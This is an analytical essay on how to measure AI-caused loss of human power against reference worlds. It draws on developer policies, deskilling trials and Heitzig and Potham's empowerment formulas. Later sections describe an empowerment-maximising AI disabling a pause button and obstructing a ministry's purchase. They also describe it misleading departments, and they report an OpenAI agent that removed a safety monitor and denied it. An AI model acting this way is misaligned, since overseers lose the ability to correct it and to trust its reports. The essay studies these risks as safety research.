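The case for marginal comparison is that it describes what a single developer can change. If one of the three companies at the port withdrew its AI, the dockers would be no better off. Anthropic argues similarly in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Google likewise says that some of its safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations adopted similar ones.

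Honesty is another consideration. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's change of approach, points out that earlier versions of the policy had also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to admit such constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. But it raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

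The port shows how that could go wrong. Each company finds, correctly, that its own AI adds nothing to the loss because the other two would cause it anyway, so all three carry on and the dockers lose 40 points. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi argues that "Reality does not grade on a curve" and so criticises OpenAI for several practices that other developers share.

Marginal risk also tends to shrink as the world becomes more dangerous. Suppose a new model would on its own give attackers a 10% chance of causing a disaster this year, independently of any other model. If existing models already give them a 1% chance, releasing the new one raises the total to 10.9%, an increase of nearly 10 percentage points, but if existing models give them a 60% chance, the total rises only 4 points, to 64%. A developer that looked only at the increase would find the same model easier to justify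 in the more dangerous world, where the need for restraint is greater.

OpenAI's conditions address part of this problem. Two developers that each had to stay more protective than the other could not keep undercutting each other. But if a third developer had almost no safeguards, both could lower theirs to just above its level. The condition about overall risk gives less protection than it seems to because, as in the last example, a further release is likely to add less risk when there is already more of it.

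A conditional promise does more to change the outcome. If each company at the port agrees to withdraw its AI once it is sure that the other two will, they can jointly restore 40 points, whereas a company that withdraws alone restores none. Anthropic makes a similar conditional promise. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying its own development if necessary. It also promises to delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet make such a case itself. However, Anthropic expects that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether these conditions hold. Outside inspection of all developers could supply that knowledge, and Anthropic's policy says that third-party oversight of every relevant developer is probably the best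 way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations.

Developers have sometimes held back without any such assurance. Constantin reported that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold after one of its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. These decisions count against the idea that competition leaves a developer no choice, but they don't yet show how long a developer can wait while its rivals continue.

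### What people would have come to want

A reference world may also have to specify what the people in it would want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) applies this idea to recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos someone sees. A *natural shift* is the way a person's preferences would have changed without the system's interference. The paper treats natural shifts as one kind of safe shift and penalises a recommender for leading people away from them.

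For example, suppose a woman who watches gardening videos moves to a flat without a garden. She would take up cookery if left to herself, but her feed promotes celebrity quarrels because they keep her watching for longer. If the reference is what she wanted at the start, the feed is penalised for a shift to either cookery or the quarrels, whereas if the reference is how her interests would have changed naturally, it is penalised only for the quarrels.

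A feed has to show something, so its absence is hard to define. The paper uses the preferences people would develop if the recommendations were random, along with their initial preferences. Random recommendations at least aren't chosen to steer anyone, though they can still introduce people to things they would never have looked for. In the paper's simulations, penalised recommenders kept people significantly closer to the safe shifts than unpenalised ones did, whether the recommenders planned only one step ahead or further.

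The method predicts the preference shifts before anyone deploys the recommender, so designers can still reject it. These predictions require a model of how preferences lead to choices. Researchers can check whether the model predicts what people click on, but not whether it is right about what they want, because nobody can observe preferences directly.

A natural shift in this sense is one that would happen without a particular recommender, though other AI systems may still influence it. Suppose three feeds each promote the same feud between two neighbourhoods, and any one of them would be enough to make residents care about it. If we remove one feed, the residents still hear about the feud from the other two, so their interest in it counts as natural. This is true whichever feed we remove, so all three would pass the test. To find out what the residents would have cared about without the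 feeds' influence, a researcher would have to remove all three at once.

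## Estimating the reference world from evidence

A researcher can remove three feeds from a simulation, but not from a city whose residents have already spent years with them. An auditor can observe how much control people have now, but has to use other people, other places, earlier dates or a model to infer how much they would have had in the reference world. Oberman's index has the same problem, since it requires an estimate of what a person could have attained without the adviser.

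### What conversations can show

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Their definition of disempowerment depends partly on people's values, which are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Examples include an AI confirming a delusion, passing moral verdicts for a user or scripting a user's messages to a partner. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

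| What the model looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Even a rate of 0.076% would amount to 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that has 100 million.

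The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. False alarms can also inflate the rates of rare categories. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues present their figures as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

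The conversations are good evidence of how distortion happens. The AI seldom invented falsehoods. More often it agreed emphatically with what users already suspected, and they built on its agreement. But we can't tell from the conversations how many of these users would have formed the same beliefs anyway. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether their partner is manipulating them, and 80 come away with a false belief. If 120 of them would have got that belief from friends or an online forum, the chatbot has reduced the number of people misled by 40. If only 20 would have, it has increased the number by 60.

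Some users sent a message that the AI had drafted, regretted it, and wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition. They are probably fair judges of what they would have sent without help. But most users who had adopted distorted beliefs kept them. Sharma and colleagues also didn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so they would miss anyone who regretted a message a week later. For these reasons, they think their rates of actual disempowerment are probably too low.

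They also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common, even within the riskiest subjects, so a change in subjects can't fully explain the increase. But the people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Comparing two dates doesn't separate these explanations from a change in the AI.

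Researchers can at least vary the AI's side of a conversation. In another test, Sharma and colleagues generated 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and selected among them with a preference model, which developers use to score replies during training. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the average reply. This compares replies the AI might have written, but it doesn't show what a user would have done after reading each one.

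### Trials with a group that has no AI

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who gets the AI, so the two groups should be alike on average in everything else. The average result in the group without AI is then an estimate of how the AI group would have done without it.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial by researchers at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Half were prompted to use an AI assistant, and everyone could search the web. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The 17-point gap is an estimate of how much the assistant reduced learning, compared with a reference world that still had search engines.

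This is an average, and it doesn't reveal how many engineers learned less because of the AI. Suppose a trial finds that 80% of tenants keep control of a decision about their home without an AI adviser, and 70% keep it with one. The average loss is 10 points. Let $b$ be the share of tenants who would keep control without the AI but lose it with the AI, and $c$ the share who would keep control only with the AI. Tenants whose result is the same either way don't affect the difference, so

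$$b - c = 0.8 - 0.7 = 0.1.$$

Since $c$ can't be negative, $b$ is at least 10%. Everyone counted in $b$ loses control with the AI, and only 30% of tenants do, so $b$ is at most 30%. The AI could therefore harm as few as 10% of tenants and help nobody, or harm as many as 30% and help 20%. Both cases would produce the same trial results, so a larger trial wouldn't distinguish them.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that these are the tightest limits the data allow. If $p_0$ is the share who do well without the AI and $p_1$ the share who do well with it, then

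$$\max(p_0 - p_1,\, 0) \;\le\; \text{share made worse off} \;\le\; \min(p_0,\, 1 - p_1).$$

Researchers can narrow the range by applying the formula to different kinds of people separately. Suppose half of the tenants in the trial have rented before.

| Tenants | Keep control without AI | Keep control with AI | Share made worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have rented before | 100% | 60% | exactly 40% |
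| First-time tenants | 60% | 80% | 0% to 20% |
| Both halves together | 80% | 70% | 20% to 30% |

The AI must therefore have harmed at least 20% of tenants, twice the minimum that can be inferred from the overall averages. The figure for experienced tenants is exact because all of them would keep control without the AI, so anyone who loses it with the AI is worse off. Kallus shows that an exact answer is possible only when people's characteristics determine their outcome either with the treatment or without it.

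After such a trial, the adviser's developer might offer it only to first-time tenants, who do better with it on average. Nobody could then prove from the trial that the adviser had harmed any customer, although it might have harmed one in five.

### Deciding whether one person was harmed

Richens and colleagues use a causal model to go beyond these limits. The model lists the relevant variables and gives a rule for how each depends on its direct causes and on a hidden factor, which stands for everything nobody measured. To judge a particular case, an analyst works out which hidden factors fit what happened. The analyst then keeps those factors, replaces the AI's action with the default action, and runs the rules again. The harm is

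$$h(a, x, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\; \max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}.$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $x$ the circumstances and $y$ the outcome. The default action is $\bar a$, and $y^*$ is an outcome it might have led to. $U$ is how good each combination of action, circumstances and outcome is for the person. The formula averages the losses over all possible $y^*$, counting gains as zero.

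Their two treatments show how much the estimated harm depends on the model. Each leaves 80% of patients alive, when only half would survive untreated. From those survival rates alone, the share of patients harmed could be anywhere from 0% to 20% for either treatment. The estimates of 0% for the gentler treatment and 10% for the riskier one also require an assumption about who dies. In the model, the riskier treatment kills patients whether or not they would have recovered by themselves. If it killed only patients who would have died anyway, the survival rates would be the same and the harm would be zero.

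The verdict then depends on a model that no trial can fully check. Richens and colleagues accept that data alone can't settle such questions, and they suggest using the upper limit when the model is uncertain. This is safe, but it assigns 20% to both treatments, so it can't help a doctor choose between them. The method can be valuable where a good model exists. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

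*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies a similar definition to AI systems that help experts make predictions. A system can do harm only where the expert would have been right without it. Under certain assumptions, designers can use ordinary records to estimate, or at least bound, the average harm, and then look for settings that keep it below a chosen limit. Predictions suit this approach because they turn out right or wrong, but there is no comparable standard for how a town should govern itself.

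### Doctors before and after AI

Many studies have no group without AI and compare people with their own past. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but used it only on certain days. The researchers compared roughly three months before the AI was introduced with three months after.

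| Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, with the AI off | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with the AI on | 25.3% |

After doctors began using AI, their detection rate without it fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When they used the AI, they found adenomas 3.1 points less often than before they had it (first row), though that difference could be chance. Comparing only the last two rows makes the AI seem to add 2.9 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of such systems in the same way, because using AI on some days may have made the doctors perform worse on days without it.

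The drop has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 procedures in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The later patients examined without AI were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the reason for referral, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had initially been highest, perhaps partly because those centres had started with an unusually good few months.

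*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill and named seasonal variation as another possible cause. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. Their attention might return soon after a hospital withdraws the AI, but a forgotten skill would take longer to rebuild.

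Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested this by withdrawing the AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

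| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may fade once the AI is gone.

The trainees' own past, though, is a poor reference, because the last phase came about 17 months after the first on average and trainees usually improve with practice. If practice alone would have brought them to 40%, the AI held them back by nearly 4 points even though their rate rose. Some also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, in one case only 14. A group of trainees who never used the AI during those months would have shown how much trainees improve without it.

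Longer use may also do more damage. Scientific American reports a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Why a society is harder

An auditor who wants to know what AI has done to a whole country can't compare it with one that is identical except for AI. Researchers can estimate a drug's average effect from thousands of patients, but the auditor can observe only one history of the country.

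Kallus assumes that one trial participant's treatment doesn't change another's result, but when the result is power, it often does. Suppose a planning committee can hear 100 objections a month, and two halves of a city supply 50 each. Researchers give one half an AI that writes persuasive objections, and the committee now hears 70 from that half and 30 from the other. The trial shows an advantage of 40 objections a month for the half with the AI. If everyone then gets the AI, each half returns to 50 and nobody gains. The committee might even stop reading objections because so many arrive, and everyone would then lose a power that AI seemed to increase in the trial.

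In a trial that gives AI to only some people, the group without it shows what it is like to lack AI while others have it, rather than what a world would be like if nobody had it. Which evidence is relevant therefore depends on which AI systems we remove from the reference world.

Comparison regions avoid part of this problem by treating a whole community as one case. Suppose a district adopts AI throughout its local government, and an index of residents' power there falls from 70 to 60. In a similar district without AI, it falls from 68 to 65. If both would otherwise have followed the same course, the AI caused 7 of the 10 lost points. But suppose 2 of the second district's 3 lost points came from the first district's AI, perhaps because a newspaper serving both districts had dismissed its reporters and begun printing the AI's press releases. Without AI, each district would have lost 1 point,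 so the AI caused 9 of the first district's 10 lost points. Any effect of AI that hits both districts equally, such as the national government depending less on taxes from wages, cancels out of the estimate.

In a staggered roll-out, a government introduces the AI at different times in different places, ideally in random order. If twelve counties get an AI benefits system, three a year, the counties still waiting show how the others might have fared without it. Random order prevents officials from starting with the counties most likely to do well. But the comparison ends when the last counties get the system, so it can't reveal effects that take ten years to appear. The waiting counties may also stop training caseworkers because they know the AI is coming, which would make the system look less damaging than it is. A government could leave a few counties without it for much longer, if their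 residents agreed.

For longer periods, auditors have to rely on forecasts, which become less certain each year. In the ten-year example, the index would have been 60 without the company's AI and is 55 with it. Suppose forecasters can estimate the yearly trend in that reference world only to within half a point. The uncertainty then grows from half a point either way after one year to 5 points after ten, so the reference level could be from 55 to 65 and the loss from 0 to 10. A court could still use that range, but it couldn't treat the 5-point loss as a measurement.

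A simulation can provide an exact reference world, but only for the society it simulates. Yang and colleagues could run the same small gridworld with either assistant, and Richens and colleagues note that a simulation's hidden factors are known, so researchers can measure what would have happened instead. Nobody has equally accurate rules for how millions of voters and employers behave. A simulated society may be more useful for testing an auditor's methods. Researchers could build one in which AI lowers the index by exactly 9 points, then check how close the comparison between districts comes to that figure.

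### Who makes the forecast

The AI being judged may well be the best forecaster available, but it shouldn't be the only one. Suppose people are at 55 with the AI. If it predicts that they would have been at 50 without it, instead of 60, a loss of 5 becomes a gain of 5. No later observation could prove the prediction wrong, because the world it describes never happens.

This could happen without any intention to deceive. If developers train several versions of an AI, let each forecast its own reference world, and keep the version with the smallest measured loss, they may simply have chosen the one most pessimistic about what people can do by themselves.

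If the AI applies the penalty before it acts, it has to forecast the actual world too, so its blind spots affect both the plan and the check on the plan. For example, if it doesn't realise that its scheduling tool will end staff meetings, it will leave those meetings out of its estimate of the loss.

Auditors could instead collect forecasts from several groups that use different methods, and publish them before deployment. Each forecast should include some predictions that can soon be tested, for example about the counties still waiting for the benefits system. The AI could contribute a forecast, as long as its own forecast doesn't set the baseline it is judged against. Adding forecasts from other AI systems may help less than it seems to, since systems trained on similar data could make the same mistakes.

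Sharma and colleagues also relied on AI to assess AI, using Claude models to rate conversations with Claude. They could check those ratings against human ones because people could read the same conversations. For a ten-year forecast, the nearest equivalent is to check the forecaster's record in the waiting counties, but that record is weak evidence of accuracy about a world where no county ever gets the system.

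## Writing the comparison into an AI's rules

A forecast of the reference world affects what an AI does only if developers build it into the AI's rules. They can do this by limiting how much power people may lose compared with a stated reference world. They can also forbid the AI from disempowering people through its own acts, or have it promote human power without stating a reference world.

Suppose a government asks an AI to take over routine budget decisions, such as which schools get new roofs first. The table gives an invented forecast of three groups' power over this spending four years later, measured in bits, as in Heitzig and Potham. Someone with 3 bits can secure any one of eight outcomes, and someone with 0 bits gets the same outcome whatever they do. For simplicity, each group counts as one person.

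| Situation | Minister | Parliament's budget committee | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day of the request | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The AI refuses and civil servants carry on | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The AI refuses and the ministry buys a rival's system | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The AI drafts options and officials decide | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| The AI takes over completely | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The residents will lose 1 bit even without AI, because the government is closing the regional offices that hear their objections. If any AI makes the decisions, the minister gains power because officials no longer delay or question the ministry's priorities. The committee then sees only the yearly totals, and nobody hears the residents.

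### A limit on losses

A limit on losses has no definite meaning until someone has settled six things.

| What the rule must state | A possible entry for the budget AI |
|---|---|
| When the reference world branches off | The day of the request |
| What the AI does in that world | It declines and refers the ministry to its own staff |
| Which AI systems that world lacks | Every AI that could make these decisions |
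| How to measure power | Bits of control over the spending, four years on |
| How large a loss to tolerate | Half a bit for each group in any four years |
| Whose power counts | The minister, the committee and the residents |

These entries set the reference world as the one in which civil servants carry on. The AI is allowed to draft options, because no group would end up with less than it would have in that world. It is not allowed to take over completely, because the committee would lose 2 bits and the residents 1, and the limit is half a bit. With other reference worlds, the verdicts differ even under the same limit.

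| Reference world | The AI drafts options | The AI takes over |
|---|---|---|
| The day of the request | breaks the limit | breaks the limit |
| No AI makes the decisions | within the limit | breaks the limit |
| Only this AI is missing, and the ministry buys a rival's | breaks the limit | within the limit |

If the reference is the day of the request, the AI breaks the limit even if it refuses, because the residents lose 1 bit when their offices close. The AI would then have a reason to obstruct the closures.

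The last row permits the takeover and forbids drafting, the milder alternative. The rival's system would have given the minister 7 bits, so an AI that leaves the minister with 3 has made the minister 4 bits worse off. If the rule didn't count the minister, it would permit drafting again, but it would still permit the takeover, because the committee and the residents would do no better under the rival's system. Developers' marginal-risk clauses use this kind of reference world.

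The tolerance needs a fixed period, because small losses would add up if every annual contract started a new comparison. It also needs to account for chance. If the limit applied to the expected loss, the AI could adopt a plan with a one-in-five chance that the committee would lose 2 bits, an expected loss of only 0.4 bits. The ministry shouldn't choose the entries alone, since the minister stands to gain 5 bits from a takeover.

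### A ban on the AI's own acts

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the company's main statement of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, takes a different approach to the largest losses. It requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026). Anthropic calls its few absolute rules hard constraints, and its announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, describes them as bright lines for behaviours Claude should never engage in. Such a rule restricts Claude's own conduct and doesn't make human power a quantity for Claude to increase or defend.

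If a rule only forbids certain acts, an AI can always obey it by refusing, because refusing is not one of those acts. Two such rules can't conflict, since one refusal satisfies both, whereas goals often conflict because an AI may have to give up some of one to get more of another.

A ban on acts also removes the main reason to interfere. Suppose a rival's system is about to take control of five ministries, and Claude could prevent this by seizing a sixth. Claude would seize it if its goal were to minimise total disempowerment, but a rule against ever seizing a ministry would forbid this, however good the argument for an exception seemed. Anthropic says bright lines can make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but also that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated.

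A ban may be weaker if the AI also has ambitious goals. A comment in the online discussion *Claude’s new constitution* reports a worry that Anthropic is training its models to have long-term goals. Even with hard constraints, such a model might more easily conclude that it should subvert human oversight for the greater good. Some people therefore prefer to train models simply to follow instructions.

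The budget request shows how much a ban on disempowering humanity leaves unprotected. If Claude refuses and the ministry buys a rival's system, the residents end up with nothing, but Claude has obeyed the rule. Claude could probably also take over the budget completely without breaking the rule, because one country's routine budget is a very small part of humanity's power, and the same would be true for the next government that asked.

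A ban can leave its reference world unstated only if it is limited to extreme cases. An AI that seized every government, for example, would leave people with less power than they have in almost any world we might use for comparison. A stricter ban, such as "never reduce anyone's control over public spending", would need all six entries from the checklist. Without them, Claude couldn't tell whether drafting options for the ministry broke the rule.

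### OpenAI's rules on human control

OpenAI combines firm limits with weaker defaults in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave. One "red-line" principle is that humanity should control both the uses of AI and the shaping of its behaviour. Under this principle, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion". The promise bans certain uses, so OpenAI can keep it by refusing to serve a customer. Refusing can't guarantee that humanity stays in control, though, because other developers may serve the same customer.

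Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the Spec with its revision of 29 October 2026 and found the red-line principles unchanged. The revision is based on five values, which Mowshowitz notes frequently conflict: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults, which users and developers can change.

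Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. "Strengthening" implies a comparison, most naturally with what people could do before they asked the model for help. That would be a starting-state baseline set just before the request.

The revised Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that privately decides what a user "really" wants or what society should choose. The model, which OpenAI now calls GPT, should instead point out overlooked consequences and help people reflect. GPT should therefore probably warn the ministry that parliament would lose oversight, and perhaps suggest drafting options instead. If the ministry still wants a complete takeover, GPT would probably carry it out unless a firmer rule applied. *Our approach to the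 Model Spec* explains that OpenAI doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

This protects the residents less well than it protects the ministry's freedom to decide, because the residents don't give the instructions. OpenAI wants GPT to consider everyone its work affects, but it has moved the principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the move, although the AI model Opus judged that it made no practical difference. OpenAI also added a rule that GPT should not get round a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. This matters for any ban on an AI's own acts, because without such a rule a model that isn't allowed to run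 the budget could hand it to another AI that is.

Models may also break the rules. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Constantin reports that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. It also says that it wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A government buying a specialised budgeting system would therefore need to ask which rules apply.

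### Promoting human power

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, states the company's core belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and ensure that people remain in control. Heitzig and Potham have worked out in detail what such an objective could look like.

Their AI doesn't try to find out what anyone really wants. It considers everything a person might want, and uses a model of human behaviour to predict how the person would pursue each goal, including the mistakes they would make. For person $h$ and possible goal $g$, let $C_h^g$ be the probability that $h$ attains $g$, discounted for delay. The person's power is

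$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} \big(C_h^g\big)^{\zeta}.$$

Suppose a minister can immediately choose any one of eight spending plans, each with a 90% chance of success. With $\zeta = 2$, the minister has $\log_2(8 \times 0.9^2) \approx 2.7$ bits, compared with $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits if success were certain.

The next formula combines individuals into a total:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

A larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the people with the least power. The table applies the formula to the budget request with $\xi = 1$.

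| The AI's response | Plain sum of bits | Total $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, civil servants carry on | 7 | 0.42 |
| Refuses, ministry buys a rival's system | 8 | −0.59 |
| Drafts options | 8 | 0.54 |
| Takes over completely | 9 | −0.59 |

The takeover is the best option by the plain sum because the minister gains so much. It is about the worst by Heitzig and Potham's total, since the residents have nothing left and the minister's gain adds little to it. Even unlimited power for the minister would raise that total only to −0.58.

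A third formula adds up the totals over time:

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, 2^{-\eta P_k}\Big)^{\rho}.$$

Here $P_k$ is the total $k$ steps from now, $\gamma$ discounts later steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over possible outcomes. A larger $\eta$ makes it harder for good years to compensate for bad ones. With $\eta = 1$ and no discounting, two years at 2 bits are better than one year at 4 bits and one at 0. A larger $\rho$ makes the AI more averse to uncertainty.

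The AI then chooses each action $a$ with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the long-term power it expects after the action. This rule, called soft maximisation, favours better options but doesn't always pick the best one. Suppose that power stays constant after the AI's choice, that $\eta = \rho = 1$, and that civil servants would carry on after a refusal. With $\beta = 5$, the AI drafts options 60% of the time, refuses 39% of the time and takes over completely 1.2% of the time. Over 400 such requests, it would take over about five times.

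Raising $\beta$ to 10 would reduce the chance of a takeover to about 0.03%, but the AI would also pursue more single-mindedly anything its measure wrongly scored as empowering. Heitzig and Potham describe the choice of $\beta$ as a trade-off between these two risks.

### How a power-promoting AI would behave

Heitzig and Potham use small models to derive some of the AI's likely behaviour. For example, it would limit the number of options it gives people, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. With $\zeta = 2$ and a moderately error-prone official, the best number of budget drafts to offer could be 19. The official would pick the intended draft 53% of the time and have 2.4 bits of power. With 100 drafts, the official would pick the intended one 17% of the time and have 1.5 bits.

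The AI would also make binding commitments when it could. People can plan better if they know how it will respond, so it might promise not to release any money until the committee approves the draft. Heitzig and Potham prove that committing is at least as good as not committing in a model with one perfectly rational person who would otherwise be unsure what the AI will do.

Their results for corrigibility, letting people correct or stop an AI, are less reassuring. In their model, a working pause button gives a person 1 more bit of power, because the person can then choose whether the AI runs. Pressing the pause button removes the AI's help only temporarily, so the AI has less reason to disable it than to disable the button that destroys the AI.

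The AI tolerates less risk of being paused when people need it more. In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. Unless the person is very unlikely to destroy the AI, the AI leaves the pause button working only if the chance of a pause at each opportunity is below about 1 in 11. If the person had only 50 bits without the AI, the same formulas would put the limit at about 1 in 100. A budgeting AI could become harder to pause as the civil servants who used to do its job leave. This is a problem for OpenAI's core belief, because an AI that promotes empowerment may resist the control that people are supposed to keep.

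The value of an off switch also depends on how designers list people's goals. In Heitzig and Potham's model, "the AI is paused" can combine with every other goal, so a working switch doubles the number of combinations a person can attain. If designers instead added "the AI is paused" as one more item to a list of 64 attainable goals, the person's power would rise only from 6 to 6.02 bits, and the AI would have little reason to keep the switch working. Heitzig and Potham warn of a similar distortion when designers divide some goals into many more variations than others.

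To discourage dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance at each step that it will stop working. Keeping trained civil servants then has value, because they could still set a budget if the AI failed. Designers could also have the AI assume it might become corrupted and start to minimise human power, which would give it a reason not to put too much under its own control.

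Heitzig and Potham also expect several behaviours that they don't formally analyse. The AI would tend to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, and would hesitate to give people the means to harm themselves or others. It might also mislead people about one another when accurate beliefs would leave them worse off. For example, an AI managing a budget might falsely tell each department that all the others were keeping to their spending limits, to make each more willing to keep to its own. The AI could also gain power faster than people do if its research produced findings that only it could understand and use.

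The AI also has reasons to intervene that it wouldn't have under a ban on its own acts. Suppose the ministry will buy a rival's system if the AI refuses, but the AI could obstruct the purchase and keep the civil servants in charge. Obstructing the purchase would raise the total from −0.59 to 0.42, and with $\beta = 5$ the AI would be about 33 times as likely to do that as to refuse and let the purchase go ahead. The AI would also prefer to move 1 bit of power from the minister to the residents, which would raise the total from 0.42 to 0.68 if civil servants were still in charge. Many people might approve of that change, but voters may have elected the minister to make those decisions.

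### Ranking options and judging a loss

A power-promoting AI doesn't need a reference world to choose between its options, because subtracting the same reference level from every option's value wouldn't change its choices. But refusing is one of the options, so the AI still has to forecast what people would do if it refused. If it expects the ministry to buy a rival's system rather than rely on civil servants, the chance that it refuses falls from 39% to about 2%, and the chance that it drafts options rises from 60% to 96%. An AI that underestimates what people can do alone will therefore get involved too often. A wrong forecast can do the same damage here as it would under a limit on losses.

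People who want to know whether the AI has disempowered them still have to choose a reference world. Suppose the AI drafts options and the residents end up with 1 bit. They have lost 1 bit since the day of the request, lost nothing compared with a world where civil servants carry on, and gained 1 bit compared with a world where the ministry buys a rival's system. Drafting was the AI's best option whichever reference world they choose, so they can't use the ranking of its options to decide whether it disempowered them.

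The sign of the total on Heitzig and Potham's scale doesn't show whether this AI made anyone's position worse, either. They treat totals below zero as disempowerment, so the complete takeover counts, at −0.59, but the rival's system leads to the same total. And a person who falls from 3 bits to 1 still has a positive score after losing most of their options.

Heitzig and Potham also show how to turn the same measure into a limit, within which an AI could assist whoever it works for. An action is permissible in state $s$ if

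$$\mathbb{E}\big[-2^{-L(s')}\big] \ge -\frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. The right-hand side is the value of a future in which total power stays at its present level, so the reference world is the present, continued indefinitely.

On the day of the budget request, the three groups have 3, 3 and 2 bits, for a total of 1 bit. If power stays constant after the AI's choice, none of its options reaches that level, so the limit forbids all of them, including refusal. Once the regional offices have closed, the present total is only 0.42 bits, and drafting options becomes permissible because it leads to 0.54. The AI would be allowed to do the same work for the ministry, with the same result for the residents, if it waited until the government had taken away their second bit.
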